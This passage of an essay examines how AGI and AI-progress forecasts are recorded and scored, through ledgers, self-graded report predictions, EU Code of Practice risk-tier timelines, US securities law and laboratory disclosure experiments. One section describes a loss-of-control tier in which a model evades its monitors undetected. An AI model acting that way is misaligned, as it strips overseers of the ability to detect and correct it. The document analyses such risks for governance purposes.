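
The mathematics forecast was the furthest off. In December 2024, the researchers' median forecast was almost 30 years away, but OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, 21 months later.

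Todd traces his errors to two habits. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read test scores as if they rose in a straight line. If a score had just doubled from 2% to 4%, the equivalent step from 10% would be to 20%, but he tended to expect 12%. He says his forecasts became more accurate once he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. This is probably the best argument for keeping numerical records, since repeated errors like these are hard to notice in a collection of remarks.

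Progress did not beat every forecast. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the software test SWE-bench Verified was 88% and the result was 81%. The claim in Todd's title that "almost everyone underestimated it" is a fair summary of the questions he chose, but a different set of tests would have produced a weaker conclusion.

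### Why the ledger and Todd give opposite impressions

Much of the difference comes from whose claims they selected. Predictions that get attention tend to be bold, and all four of the ledger's misses came from famous people predicting something dramatic within a few years. The LEAP panelists answered questions other people had written, and nobody picked their answers for being striking. Todd also thinks company leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly, so his assessment of that group differs from the ledger's in the size of the error.

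Deadlines add to the effect. A claim that AI will do something within a year settles quickly, whereas LeCun's and Hassabis's longer forecasts are still pending. A young ledger's settled claims therefore come disproportionately from forecasters who set short deadlines. A forecast of slow progress can also be proven wrong early, if AI reaches the milestone decades ahead of schedule, but the ledger will show this only if its keepers included the forecast. The researchers' 2054 median isn't among the ledger's 11 claims.

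If the ledger's keepers added that median and Todd's two test scores and counted all three as misses, the hit rate would fall from one in five to one in eight. Someone who saw only the hit rate might conclude that AI was even more overhyped than before, although all three added forecasts were too cautious. A useful tally would at least count the misses that were too early separately from those that were too late.

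Counting a median as a miss is also a little unfair, because a median leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date. An arrival within two years of the survey was surely a surprise, but to measure how large a surprise, scorers need the probability researchers gave to 2026. Todd gave a probability for the same event, so scorers can grade him properly.

The remaining difference between the ledgers is how they treat near misses. Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged this "probably false in a straightforward sense". But by January 2026, four months after the deadline, leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI were telling Fortune that AI wrote all of their code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

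A few engineers don't represent a whole company, and the verdict still depends on whose code counts. If Amodei meant code at companies like his own, he was probably a few months early. If he meant "all code", as The Information paraphrased him, he was much further off. Todd's allowance of six to 18 months would run from September 2025 to September 2026 for this claim. The ledger has no such allowance and marks the claim as missed, the same mark it would give if AI still wrote almost no code.

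Each method suits a different user. An investor who needed the change to happen by September 2025 should care about the deadline. A university redesigning its programming courses would have done better to believe Amodei, whose forecast was four months too early, than someone who expected the same change in 2035. A log can serve both by recording whether the claim met its deadline and the date it came true, if it does. It could also give the ratio of actual to predicted waiting time. A change that was predicted to take six months but takes a year has a ratio of 2, while the mathematics result has a ratio of about 0.06. The AI Futures Project did something similar when it graded *AI 2027* by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace.

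Credit for near misses does need a limit. Without one, a forecaster whose dates keep slipping could claim forever to be slightly early.

### The State of AI Report's marks for itself

Some forecasters grade their own predictions. Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI companies, publishes the annual State of AI Report. Since 2018, each edition has ended with predictions for the next 12 months, which the following edition marks as a hit, a partial or a miss. By October 2026, the State of AI Report had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit.

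The ten predictions from 2025 did worse, with two hits, five partials and three misses. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, a forum post from the previous autumn, had called the set aggressive and reported a language model's estimate that about 3.1 would come true. Partials made up eight of the 59 earlier grades but half of the new ones. The year's score is 20% if partials count as zero and 45% if they count as half.

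The State of AI Report's scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027*, gives a reason for each mark. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary on the report, the report's rule is to grade a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not just the easiest. A partial mark means that the prediction got the general direction right but failed a specific condition.

| Prediction from 2025 | Mark | Does the mark follow the rule? |
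|---|---|---|
| A major retailer gets over 5% of online sales from AI agents, and advertising spending on agents reaches $5 billion | Miss | Yes: no evidence that either figure was reached |
| Trump orders a ban on state AI laws, and the Supreme Court finds it unconstitutional | Partial | Yes: he issued an order against state laws, but there was no such ruling |
| Opposition to data centers sweeps the US and sways some 2026 elections | Partial | Too early to say: the report came out before the November vote |
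| A major AI lab returns to open-sourcing its best models to win over the US administration | Hit | Doubtful: the reasons name several releases but don't establish the motive |

State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists the data center prediction among its strongest calls, but says the effect on the election was unresolved. It would have been more accurate to mark the prediction "open until November."

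Some of the older grades are generous. A 2023 prediction said that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. It is marked as a hit because an earlier song "already did this" and another reached number 27 in Germany. Another 2023 prediction said that a large AI company would acquire a maker of specialized chips. Despite the report's promise never to edit its original wording, the 2024 edition "broadened" this one to "acquires or builds", according to a note on the scorecard, and it also counts as a hit. The report deserves much credit for publishing its reasons, without which readers could not find these problems. The launch essay, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), is more selective and mentions three past successes and no misses.

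Lee thinks the failed retail prediction was the most useful of the ten. Because it included numbers, readers learned that shopping by AI agents had begun but was still small.

Scores that forecasters give themselves can't be compared, because some predictions are much safer than others. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. One was that no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Benaich's team mostly predicts unusual events, and points out that a forecaster who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen "would score well and say nothing".

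### "AGI 2027"

The last of the report's nine new predictions reads only "AGI 2027." Lee objected that it has no definition, and the official scorecard doesn't give one. State of AI Report says every prediction has "a named event, a threshold, a deadline", but this one has only a loosely named event and a year. The only explanation Lee found was a single line saying, in effect, that AI is advancing too fast to expect a later date.

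Even the period the prediction covers is uncertain. The nine predictions are for the next 12 months, which end in October 2027, but "2027" would normally include December. If the next edition also comes out in October, graders will have to judge the prediction with almost three months of the year left.

Lee offers two defenses of the line. First, it may be more of a declaration than a measurement. Second, leaving the definition blank could be honest, since the choice of definition largely decides the answer. The second defense is weak because a forecaster can give one probability for a demanding definition and another for a loose one. Benaich could still add a note under the original wording that adopts an existing definition, such as LEAP's, and states a probability.

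Marcus has predicted that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. Without a shared definition of AGI, he and Benaich could each grade his own forecast as correct. Outside graders may not help, because some defer to the forecaster. The markets set up in the forum post on the 2025 predictions follow the rule that "their self-assessment wins". Under that rule, traders in a market on "AGI 2027" would be betting on how Benaich grades himself.

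### Can a track record show who is right about AGI?

Every AGI forecast whose deadline has passed has either failed or ended in an argument about definitions. Sarma and colleagues conclude in their RAND report that nobody can yet check whether forecasters are well calibrated on AGI, however many other questions they have answered.

Scoring the failed forecasts makes the problem worse because it rewards always answering 0%. Until AGI arrives, every question about whether it will come by a given date resolves as "no" when the date passes, so that answer gets the best possible Brier score. Someone who always gave it would have beaten every thoughtful forecaster since 1958, and would keep doing so until the year AGI came. A long list of failed AGI forecasts, like the Archive's, has the same limitation. It shows that many people were overconfident, but it would look the same shortly before a correct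 forecast.

The best-known study of older AI timeline predictions, published by Armstrong and Sotala in 2015, examined 95 of them. Sarma and colleagues quote it as finding that experts' predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Most historical predictions were informal, with fuzzy targets and no systematic tracking, which limits what any study of them can show. The finding is a good reason not to defer to someone about AGI merely because they are an expert, but it is little help in judging whether forecasts based on today's systems are too early or too late.

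Short-range questions can provide scores now, but Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at them may not carry over to AGI. It doesn't always carry over even between much closer subjects. Todd's forecast of six-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 looked on track in October, but he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major mathematics problem by the end of 2027. An analysis of the State of AI report's predictions up to 2024 scores them at 75% for industry, 63% for research and 38% for both geopolitics and investment, counting partly correct predictions as half. Geopolitics and investment have only four predictions each, so the gaps may be partly luck. Still, an overall score would be a poor guide to the report's reliability on any one of these subjects, let alone on AGI.

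### Who should keep the log?

Outsiders have less stake in the verdict than speakers do, but they may misread the claim, as the radiologist case suggests. The sensible division is for speakers, who know what they meant, to write the milestone and probabilities, and for someone else to store and grade them. When a speaker has supplied no criteria, the ledger's keeper can draft a rule, send it to the speaker before the deadline, and publish the reply or note that none came. In 2016, one message to Hinton would have been enough to clarify whether he meant performance or jobs.

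Choosing claims fairly is harder. The AI Forecast Ledger added Hinton's prediction roughly five years after its target date, when people already knew how many radiologists there were. A keeper who adds old claims already knows how they turned out, and spectacular failures are easier to remember than modest successes. The ledger's six open claims are better evidence because the keepers listed them without knowing the results.

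Grading every prediction in a batch keeps a ledger's keeper from dropping the dull ones or picking out the embarrassing ones, but it doesn't make vague predictions gradable. The Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* describes how a university team in Mexico took all 65 expert predictions about AI and law that *The National Law Review* had published for 2025, split them into 141 separate claims, and checked each one. The team found no probabilities, concrete deadlines or criteria in the collection, and many of the predictions were so vague that they could hardly fail.

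The keeper of a ledger of AGI claims could announce in advance which claims it will include. These might be every dated prediction by the heads of the ten largest AI companies and by ten prominent skeptics, plus the median from every large survey. The keeper would enter each one within a month of publication. Older claims could go in a separate tally. Someone would still have to choose the ten skeptics, but before knowing who was right.

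The ledger's keeper also has to last until the forecasts can be graded. The Archive has an open entry for Nick Bostrom, who argued in 1998 for expecting superhuman AI by 2033, and LEAP's experts have given probabilities for dates as late as 2100. A volunteer's website is unlikely to survive that long. A university or forecasting institute is more likely to, particularly if it deposits copies with a public archive. A successor could then continue the log without relying on the first keeper's version of what people said.

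## The EU code and US law on company forecasts

With a ledger, people can grade only the forecasts that speakers choose to publish. The European Union has gone further by getting some AI companies to put forecasts in writing. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter must estimate when its models will cross a new threshold of danger. This is the closest existing rule to the proposed standard, but it concerns dangerous capabilities rather than AGI, and the forecasts go to a regulator. US securities law doesn't require companies to make such forecasts, but it determines when investors can sue over one that turns out wrong.

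### What companies must estimate

The EU rule depends on systemic risk tiers. Each tier is a level of danger that a company defines for one kind of risk, mainly by what a model can do. The chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues requires tiers to be measurable, and each company must define at least one that its model has not reached. Every signatory needs tiers for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people.

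The company describes these tiers in a Safety and Security Framework. For each risk, Measure 1.1 requires the company to estimate when it "will have a model that exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing models. The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", so a single date seems to be acceptable too. The company must also give its reasons, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". If its forecast assumed that no government would slow development, it would therefore have to disclose that. The AI Futures Project did not clearly disclose this assumption until August 2026.

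The forecast covers the company's own models, including unreleased ones. A company can correctly predict that it will reach a tier in 2029 even if a rival reaches it in 2027, and the public may not learn of either event at the time.

Companies must keep the framework up to date and review it at least once a year after putting a model on the market. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, receives an unredacted copy within five business days. If a company changes a forecast date, the Office can see when it did so and the reason it gave.

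Before releasing a model, the company must also describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ in capability. The description only has to be "high-level", but it is a forecast that the Office could check within a year.

Signing is voluntary, and the chapter's chairs assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The AI Act itself is binding. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrections, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

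### Why a risk tier is not AGI

A model can reach the highest cyber tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working attacks on them, all without human help. The same model could still be unable to do most office jobs.

The highest tier for loss of control is much closer to AGI. The model must be better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, able to work alone for long periods, and stealthy enough that people monitoring it cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading their control. An AI that could do every remote job but could be monitored reliably would count as AGI by many definitions without reaching this tier. OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

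### What an entry looks like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives companies a template with blanks for the chance of exceeding the current tier within some number of months, for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the arrival date, and for the justification, assumptions and uncertainties. The example below shows how a company might fill it in on 1 January 2027, using OpenAI's highest cyber tier as the milestone. The numbers and reasons are invented.

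| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 4 months (end of April 2027) |
| 50th percentile | 14 months (end of February 2028) |
| 90th percentile | 48 months (end of 2030) |
| Justification | Recent models find many flaws but seldom complete an attack on a well-defended system alone |
| Assumptions | Computing power grows as planned, and no law stops training |
| Uncertainties | Tests may understate what the model can do with better tools |

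This is far more informative than "AGI by 2027", but the percentiles are hard to score. Suppose the company reaches the tier in June 2028. The Brier scores for the three dates are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.09. A company that had put its 10th percentile at one month and its 90th at a hundred years would also have scored 0.09. Any forecaster whose range contains the arrival date gets that score, however wide the range, because the probabilities are fixed and the forecaster chooses the dates.

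The template's other blank, for the probability within some number of months, would solve this if every company used the same periods. A company that sees more than a 10% chance of never building such a model could also fill it in, even though it has no 90th percentile to report.

Milestones of this kind also go out of date. METR's sample tier for AI research, written in August 2025, covers models that either succeed half the time on machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours or more than double researchers' speed. OpenAI says its AI research intern can already do some tasks that take people several days. A company using METR's tier would probably have to forecast a harder one by now. The old estimate should stay in the record because it can now be checked against what happened.

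The frameworks that companies publish are less informative than the template. OpenAI released its framework in late May 2026, according to CIO Dive. It also serves as the public summary of the confidential document that the EU code requires. The framework describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but gives no dates for them, and its table of contents has no section on timelines. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI would be forecasting. OpenAI may well have given the AI Office estimates for all four risks.

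Anthropic has also published a framework, mainly to comply with a California law. Its announcement describes tiers, safeguards and the response to incidents, but does not mention forecasts. Neither company is necessarily breaking the code by leaving dates out of a public document. Under METR's sample, which follows the code closely, a company would publish summaries only "as necessary".

### The proposal to pool the answers

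Companies that have signed the code meet the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce. At its meeting on 27 March 2026, the taskforce considered an idea for collecting timeline estimates more regularly. Each company would answer twice a year, and the answers would appear only in aggregated, anonymous form. Companies asked about the frequency and what the exercise would mean for their compliance.

CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes the taskforce's next reported discussion of the chapter, on 17 July. The participants discussed how companies can learn from the use of their models after release. They also discussed clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases something dangerous, which the Office wants to confine to exceptional cases. Neither CADE's account nor the European Commission's short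 notice of the meeting mentions forecasts, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a decision on the idea since.

The companies had good reason to ask about compliance, because the code requires a company to take measures before it proceeds if it can foresee its risks soon becoming unacceptable. If a company tells the Office that a new tier is six months away, the Office may ask why the safeguards for that tier aren't ready. A company could therefore give the Office a later date than it expects, to avoid questions, and give investors an earlier one, to make its product seem more valuable.

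Anonymity would reduce the pressure on companies to adjust their answers to suit the regulator. It would also encourage them to report embarrassing beliefs, such as that they will probably miss a goal their chief executive has announced. But nobody outside could then hold a company to its answer. Suppose five companies each estimate their own chance of reaching their next tier by the end of 2028, the estimates average 20%, and four of the companies reach it. The public would learn that the group had been too cautious, but not which companies had predicted this progress or whether the one making the boldest public claims had privately answered 5%.

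Anonymity would also be hard to protect with so few companies. For example, the Office might publish an average of 30% from five companies, then an average of 35% after a sixth joins. If the first five haven't changed their answers, the total has risen from 150 to 210, so the sixth company must have answered 60%. The Office could make individual answers harder to work out by publishing rounded medians and waiting until several new companies have joined before updating the figures.

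Averages would also need careful labeling. If five companies each see a 20% chance of reaching a tier by some date, the average is 20%, but the chance that at least one of them reaches it would be 67% if their progress were independent (1 − 0.8⁵). Their progress is surely related, since they use similar methods and chips, so the true chance is probably between 20% and 67%. A government preparing for the first dangerous model needs to know the chance that at least one company succeeds rather than the average, and the Office would have to ask for it separately.

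The companies' tiers differ, too. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the Office is enforcing definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare. She proposes a public taxonomy that would show companies' safety choices without dictating them. For forecasts, it would help to have a stricter rule under which each company estimated the date for one shared tier as well as its own, so that the average would at least refer to a single milestone.

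### How close the code comes to the standard

| Element | What the code requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable milestone | A measurable tier for each major risk | A shared definition and an independent adjudicator |
| Probabilities at several dates | Estimated timelines with reasons; ranges and distributions are optional | Compulsory probabilities and common dates |
| Log | Dated versions with explanations of changes, open to the AI Office | A public record and a duty to score |

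The code requires companies to update their estimates, but its biggest gap is that the rules on timelines do not require anyone to score the old ones against what happened. The closest requirement is in the rules on safety margins, the extra caution a company applies when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. These margins must account for possible weaknesses in the company's risk assessments, and one example is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company that had repeatedly reached tiers earlier than it predicted would have a strong reason to widen its margins, though this is not explicit in the code.

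The Office could score the forecasts without giving companies any new duty, since it already holds dated frameworks with names on them. It could grade each company privately and publish only the combined results, which would keep business plans confidential. A company would still usually be the first to know whether its model had reached a tier, so the Office would need to check some of the companies' judgments itself.

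Companies could also make somebody responsible for the task. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the code under which companies assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, and includes a checklist. A similar guide to timeline estimates could recommend common dates and a yearly comparison of forecasts with results.

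Confidentiality has a justification here, because an estimate of when a model will be able to attack critical systems may reveal a company's training plans and might interest attackers. The code also preserves commercial confidentiality and treats information about future business as subject to change. But most of these reasons weaken with time, so the Office and the companies could agree to publish each estimate three years later, when it would reveal little about current plans and people could still learn from the errors.

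The timeline rule also does not cover interviews. A chief executive can say on a podcast that AGI will arrive in 2027 while the company's framework gives 2030 for its next tier, and the rule does not require anyone to reconcile the two dates. They might be consistent, since they refer to different milestones. The Office is the only outside body that could routinely notice the difference and ask the company about it.

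### What US securities law protects

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives public companies a safe harbor, or legal shield, for "forward-looking statements", which include revenue projections and management's plans for future products. OpenAI's aim of building an automated researcher by March 2028 would probably qualify if a listed company announced it. A general prediction about when anyone will build AGI fits the definition less clearly.

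US law can protect a company from investor lawsuits over a forecast if the company identifies the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful cautionary language. That language has to name important factors that could make the result differ from the forecast, so saying only that the future is uncertain normally isn't enough. A company with a 2028 goal might warn that data centers could open late, that its training methods could stop improving, or that regulators could restrict the work. Even when the warnings are inadequate, investors lose if they cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

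Executives can also rely on the safe harbor when they speak, if they say they are making a forecast, warn that results could differ materially, and direct listeners to a document listing the risks. This is why calls with investors usually open with a scripted warning, which podcast interviews usually lack.

The shield does not cover initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, or companies that don't yet file regular public reports. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when they published their 2025 dates, so it did not protect those statements. It also applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can still act.

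A forecast in an offering document carries more legal risk for a company than one in an ordinary report. People who buy the shares can sue over a materially misleading statement in the registration statement, the document a company files before the sale, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. An older SEC rule still protects forecasts in these filings if the company made them in good faith and on a reasonable basis, and courts may dismiss a claim when specific warnings accompanied the forecast.

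In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company is not liable for a sincere opinion in a registration statement just because it proved wrong. The company can be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if leaving out facts about the opinion's basis made the statement misleading. A company that wrote "we believe we will build AGI by 2029" could be liable if its own researchers had advised that this was very unlikely and it had kept that from investors.

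US law does little to support the third element of the standard. Under the 1995 act, the safe harbor creates no duty to update a forecast, so a company can often leave an old date in place without comment, though other rules may sometimes require it to correct what it told investors.

### Does liability make companies vague?

Liability gives companies one clear reason to be vague, because American courts generally dismiss claims over "puffery", statements so general and optimistic that no reasonable investor would rely on them. The table shows how this might affect a listed company outside a public offering.

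| Statement | Likely legal position | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI is coming soon" | Probably puffery | No |
| "We will build AGI by 2028" | Open to challenge if investors can show the speaker knew it was false | Only with a definition of AGI |
| "We see a 40% chance of building a system that meets this definition by the end of 2028", with specific risks | Probably protected if the company believes it | Yes |

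A cautious lawyer would be comfortable with the first statement or the third. The first takes no work, whereas the third requires the company to produce a defensible estimate and keep a list of risks current. The third statement also gives investors a number to compare with the company's internal documents, including any forecast written for the AI Office. If that forecast put the chance at 10%, the company would have difficulty defending a public estimate of 40%. That possibility might lead companies to write wider ranges for the Office as well.

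Still, the law does not penalize precision as such. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), investors sued because Tesla had missed its goal of making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. A federal appeals court ruled for Tesla, holding that the safe harbor covered the goal, even though its number and deadline were easy to check, and Tesla's statements that it was "on track" to meet it.

Giving a probability may even be legally safer than giving only a date. If a company says an event is 40% likely and it doesn't happen, that doesn't make the statement false, because the company had told investors the event probably wouldn't happen. To show deception, investors would have to show that the company believed something else. Companies therefore seem to have less legal reason to be vague than their habit of vagueness suggests, although a company may reasonably want to avoid even a lawsuit it would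 win.

The speakers' behavior also suggests that liability is only part of the explanation. Elon Musk runs a listed company and has kept naming dates for years. Jakub Pachocki hedged OpenAI's 2026 and 2028 goals when the company was private and he gained no safe-harbor protection by doing so. Greg Brockman presented the "AGI era" as a personal belief, which would equally suit a company worried about lawsuits before a share sale and one that wanted the publicity without an argument about definitions.

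California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers statements to the public as well as to investors. It bars developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. An executive might break this rule by telling an interviewer that a dangerous capability was ten years away when the company's own staff expected it within months. Giving a date for AGI without mentioning danger probably would not break it.

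OpenAI's offering documents would be a good place to look for the effect of liability, because its executives have already publicly named a milestone and a date. A prospectus could repeat the March 2028 goal with its risks, replace the date with "in the coming years", or omit the goal. If the prospectus left out the date while executives kept using it in interviews, fear of lawsuits would be a likely reason. Executives' silence around the time of the offering would be weaker evidence, since US law restricts how companies promote an offering and lawyers commonly advise executives to say little until it is over.

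## Experiments on vague disclosure and scored forecasting

Speakers can have reasons to be vague that are unrelated to lawsuits. According to one economic theory, precise statements are not credible when the speaker wants listeners to believe something slightly different from the truth. Another theory predicts that vagueness should disappear even without a rule against it, because skeptical listeners will assume the worst about whatever a speaker withholds. Economists have tested this prediction in laboratories. Psychologists have spent decades persuading people to put numbers on their forecasts and scoring the results.

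### Why an interested speaker is imprecise

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on what the sender says. The sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver can't check it, a situation economists call cheap talk.

Suppose an executive has a private estimate of the probability that AGI will arrive by 2030, and investors initially consider every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The investors want to know the executive's estimate, but the executive wants them to believe a figure 10 points higher. If investors took numbers at face value, an executive who believed 40% would say 50%. Investors would learn to subtract 10, the executive would start adding 20, and soon investors could learn nothing from the numbers.

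A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the executive can say only "low", understood as under 30%, or "high", understood as 30% or more. Investors will guess the middle of the range, which is 15% or 65%. An executive who believes 20% wants investors to think 30%, and 15% is closer to that than 65% is, so the executive does best by honestly saying "low". An executive who believes 40% does best with "high" for the same reason. Neither gains by lying, but investors learn only which of two wide ranges the belief falls in.

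The table shows the most detailed messages that stay credible in the textbook version of the model, where both sides' losses grow with the square of the error. Each range is wider than the one below it by four times the gap between what the speaker believes and what the speaker wants listeners to believe.

| Gap | Credible messages | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 | 0–4%, 4–16%, 16–36%, 36–64%, 64–100% |
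| 5 points | 3 | 0–13%, 13–47%, 47–100% |
| 10 points | 2 | 0–30%, 30–100% |
| 25 points | 1 | 0–100% |

The highest range is always the widest, so the most optimistic message is the least informative. For a skeptic who wants AGI to seem further off than it is, the most dismissive message is the least informative. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) show that the speaker can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but the listener learns nothing if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

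Any standard that only asks for numbers has a problem. An executive who has to state a probability can inflate it, and sensible investors will treat "70%" as they treated "high". The number becomes more informative if the speaker is penalized for a bad forecast, or if someone can check the number against evidence.

### Why silence should give the speaker away

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the speaker can withhold information but can't lie about it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began this second family of models separately in 1981. These models apply to a company's written internal forecast if an auditor can confirm its contents, but not to an executive's private belief.

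In a hypothetical example, three AI companies forecast internally that they have a 60%, 40% and 20% chance, respectively, of reaching some milestone by 2030. Investors know the three figures but not which company has which, and each company wants to look as close to the milestone as possible.

1. If all three stay silent, investors assign each the average, 40%. The company with 60% gains by publishing its forecast.
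2. Investors now know that the silent companies have 40% and 20%, so they assign each of them 30%. The company with 40% gains by publishing.
3. Only one company is still silent, and investors know that its figure is 20%.

Economists call this unraveling, and it needs no regulator. It should also reveal the figure behind a vague statement. If the second company announces "at least 40%", investors can reason that a company whose figure was 60% would have said "at least 60%", and conclude that the figure is 40%.

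The argument is weaker for AGI claims because listeners often don't know whether the speaker has a forecast to hide. Suppose that half of all companies have never made one, that investors would assign such a company 40% if they knew, and that the other half are divided equally among forecasts of 60%, 40% and 20%. The companies with 60% and 40% still publish, but three-quarters of the silent companies now have nothing to reveal. Investors therefore assign each silent company 35%, and the company with 20% gains 15 points by staying silent.

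Investors also have to know whether the speaker would rather have people expect AGI early or late. A company that wants investors to expect AGI soon and regulators to expect it late has no single "bad" figure that investors could infer from its silence. Even when both conditions hold, unraveling depends on listeners being suspicious enough, which an experiment can test.

### What happened in the laboratory

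In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had senders with private information choose whether to reveal it to receivers. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be trusting, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about what the silent senders had hidden.

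*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) added vague messages. At a university laboratory in Munich, 158 people each played 15 rounds as either a sender or a receiver. In every round a sender saw a whole number from 0 to 5, each equally likely, and a receiver tried to guess it. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers for more accurate ones. After each round both saw the true number.

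The experimenters let 80 of the participants play with vague messages, so a sender could disclose any range that contained the true number. A sender with a 2, for example, could truthfully say "2 to 5". The other 78 played under a precise rule, which required a sender to disclose the exact number or send nothing. A fully skeptical receiver who hears "2 to 5" guesses 2, while a naive one guesses 3.5, the middle of the range.

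| Result | Vague messages allowed | Only precise messages |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who disclosed something | 75% | 51.5% |
| Average number held by those who disclosed | 3.08 | 3.59 |
| Average guess | 2.85 | 2.66 |
| Average guess when senders followed their best strategy | 3.40 | 2.87 |

Most senders discovered the tactic without help. Senders with a 3 most often reported "3 to 5", and those with a 4 most often reported "4 to 5". The phrase "as soon as 2027" works in much the same way. It gives listeners the most impressive date and remains true if the speaker expects AGI later.

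Deversi and colleagues classified 57% of receivers as sophisticated and the rest as naive. The precise rule cut the naive receivers' average error by about a quarter of a point on the six-number scale. Sophisticated receivers did slightly worse under it, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The model predicts such a loss because a sophisticated receiver can decode "2 to 5" but can't tell which low number a sender has when the sender stays silent.

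Across all receivers, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. It became significant when the researchers kept only the 70% of interactions in which the sender had followed the theoretically best strategy. They argue that professional communicators resemble those senders, which is plausible, but they ran this analysis after seeing the data. The evidence that precision protects naive listeners is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves communication overall.

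Receivers also learned to guess lower. Their average guess fell from 32% of the way up the range left open by the message in the first five rounds with vague messages to 19% in the last five. They still overestimated, even after seeing senders exploit them repeatedly during a session of about 45 minutes. People who listen to AGI forecasts may wait years to learn how informative a single "as soon as" claim was. Forecasts of next year's test scores would give them more practice at judging such claims.

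### A voluntary norm or a mandatory one

The precise rule in Munich resembles a voluntary norm under which nobody has to discuss AGI dates, but anyone who does must give probabilities. The experiment suggests that such a norm would mainly protect inexperienced listeners, and that some speakers would say nothing. Disclosure fell by almost a third in the laboratory. It seems likely to fall among chief executives too, but they have many other reasons to talk, so the laboratory result is a poor guide to how much.

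A mandatory disclosure rule would address silence, but it would also need to require precision. Deversi and colleagues call this "crucial", because a sender who must disclose but may be vague can give a range such as "0 to 5". The EU code accepts time ranges of any width, so it allows this kind of vagueness.

They also see reasons not to make disclosure mandatory. A regulator may be unable to tell whether a firm is hiding information or never had any. Firms may also collect less information if they can't use it selectively, and a company that had to publish its internal AGI forecasts might stop writing them down.

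Germany's main consumer-testing organization, Stiftung Warentest, has a rule that falls between the two. It gives each product an exact mark and a category such as "very good", and a manufacturer may not advertise the category without the mark. Similarly, defendants in most US courts may refuse to testify, but if they do testify, they can be cross-examined on all relevant issues. An equivalent rule for AGI timelines would prohibit anyone from advertising "2027" without stating its probability.

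The Munich laboratory setting differs from the AGI debate because every sender knew the exact number, while nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Deversi and colleagues warn that forcing precision on someone who is vague because of real uncertainty would make listeners too confident. A rule requiring a single year would have this effect, but one requiring probabilities at several dates would mostly avoid it.

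In a related experiment, *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, Hagenbach and Perez-Richet found that senders disclosed fully when their interests matched the receiver's and used vague messages when their interests differed. This supports treating vagueness as a warning sign when the speaker clearly gains from it, at least if the speaker has something definite to disclose.

### Forecasting tournaments

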